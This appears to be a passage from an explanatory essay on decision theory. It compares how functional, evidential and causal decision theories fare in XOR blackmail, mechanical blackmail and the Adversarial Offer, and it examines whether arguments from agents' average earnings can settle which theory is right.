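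Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their definition of a fair problem is incomplete. A game could punish anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular follower of FDT. The outcome depends only on what each player does, so the game meets the definition, but that follower always loses. Her result should be compared with a causal agent's result in a game built around a copy of the causal agent, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to construct the matching game in general. They have not found an intuitively fair problem in which FDT earns less than a rival, but without an exact definition it is hard to say how much that proves.

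Like mechanical blackmail, XOR blackmail and the Adversarial Offer seem fair by their definition. In each, the agent knows the rules, and the predictor responds only to what the agent will do or would do in that game. The outcome of XOR blackmail also depends on whether the house happens to have termites, but the chance of termites is the same for agents who pay and agents who refuse.

Wells's stricter standard also requires the agents to have the same opportunities. XOR blackmail meets it too if the comparison starts before any letter is sent, because termites are equally common among payers and refusers, and ignoring the letter costs nothing. With a 1 per cent chance of termites, followers of EDT then do $990 worse on average than followers of CDT. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise argues that evidential agents' greater wealth in Newcomb problems doesn't vindicate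 EDT, because their success doesn't generalise.

Mechanical blackmail does not meet Wells's standard, because the blackmailer threatens only agents who would pay. EDT and CDT do equally badly in this case, so comparing earnings could only favour a third theory over both. *On Functional Decision Theory* replies much as Lewis does, noting that a blackmail victim would be better off if the blackmailer knew him to be irrational.

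The Adversarial Offer also gives people different opportunities, but that does not excuse the buyer's loss. If the seller predicted that someone would buy nothing, both boxes hold $3, so people who decline usually have more money available to them than people who buy. They take none of it and still end up 25 cents better off on average. The buyer cannot blame the seller for withholding the money, because at least one box always holds $3, and he could have kept his dollar.

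### Who counts as facing the same choice?

A comparison of earnings means little until one has decided whom to compare. Schwarz illustrates this in *Why ain'cha rich?* with first-class passengers, who are all rich, although buying a first-class ticket is not a way to become rich. Ahmed compares people who have the same information when they choose. Schwarz compares people for whom everything outside their control is the same. Defenders of FDT compare everyone who plays the game, even if they see different things. The results below are for the games in this dispute and assume accurate predictors who occasionally make mistakes.

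| | Same information | Same facts outside their control | Everyone in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box does better | Both boxes do better | One box does better |
| XOR blackmail, after the letter | Payers do better | Refusers do better | Refusers do better |
| Mechanical blackmail, after the demand | Payers do better | Payers do better | Refusers do better |
| Adversarial Offer | Keeping the dollar does better | Buying a full box does better | Keeping the dollar does better |

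The columns largely match what EDT, CDT and FDT recommend, in that order. The causal buyer in the Adversarial Offer is an exception only because he doesn't know which box is full. Schwarz concludes that arguments from earnings always beg the question, because each side uses the standard it is defending to choose its comparison. He admits he has no neutral argument for his own choice either.

Some losses do not depend on how one groups people. In Wells's game, someone who pays the $2,000 fee and takes the box for free is $2,000 poorer than someone who looks at the light and takes the box for free, whether the box holds the cheque or the invoice. An evidential agent who pays to have her mail stopped in XOR blackmail is poorer by that fee than someone who reads the letter and refuses to pay, whether or not there are termites. The causal buyer who pays 20 cents to cancel the Adversarial Offer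 is 20 cents poorer than someone who neither cancels nor buys, whatever the boxes hold.

These losses are better evidence against a theory than a low average is, because the agent's own theory ranked the cheaper plan higher when she paid the fee. The fee therefore shows that this ranking conflicts with what the theory would recommend later, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. Someone who judges each choice only by its consequences can still say that both were right.
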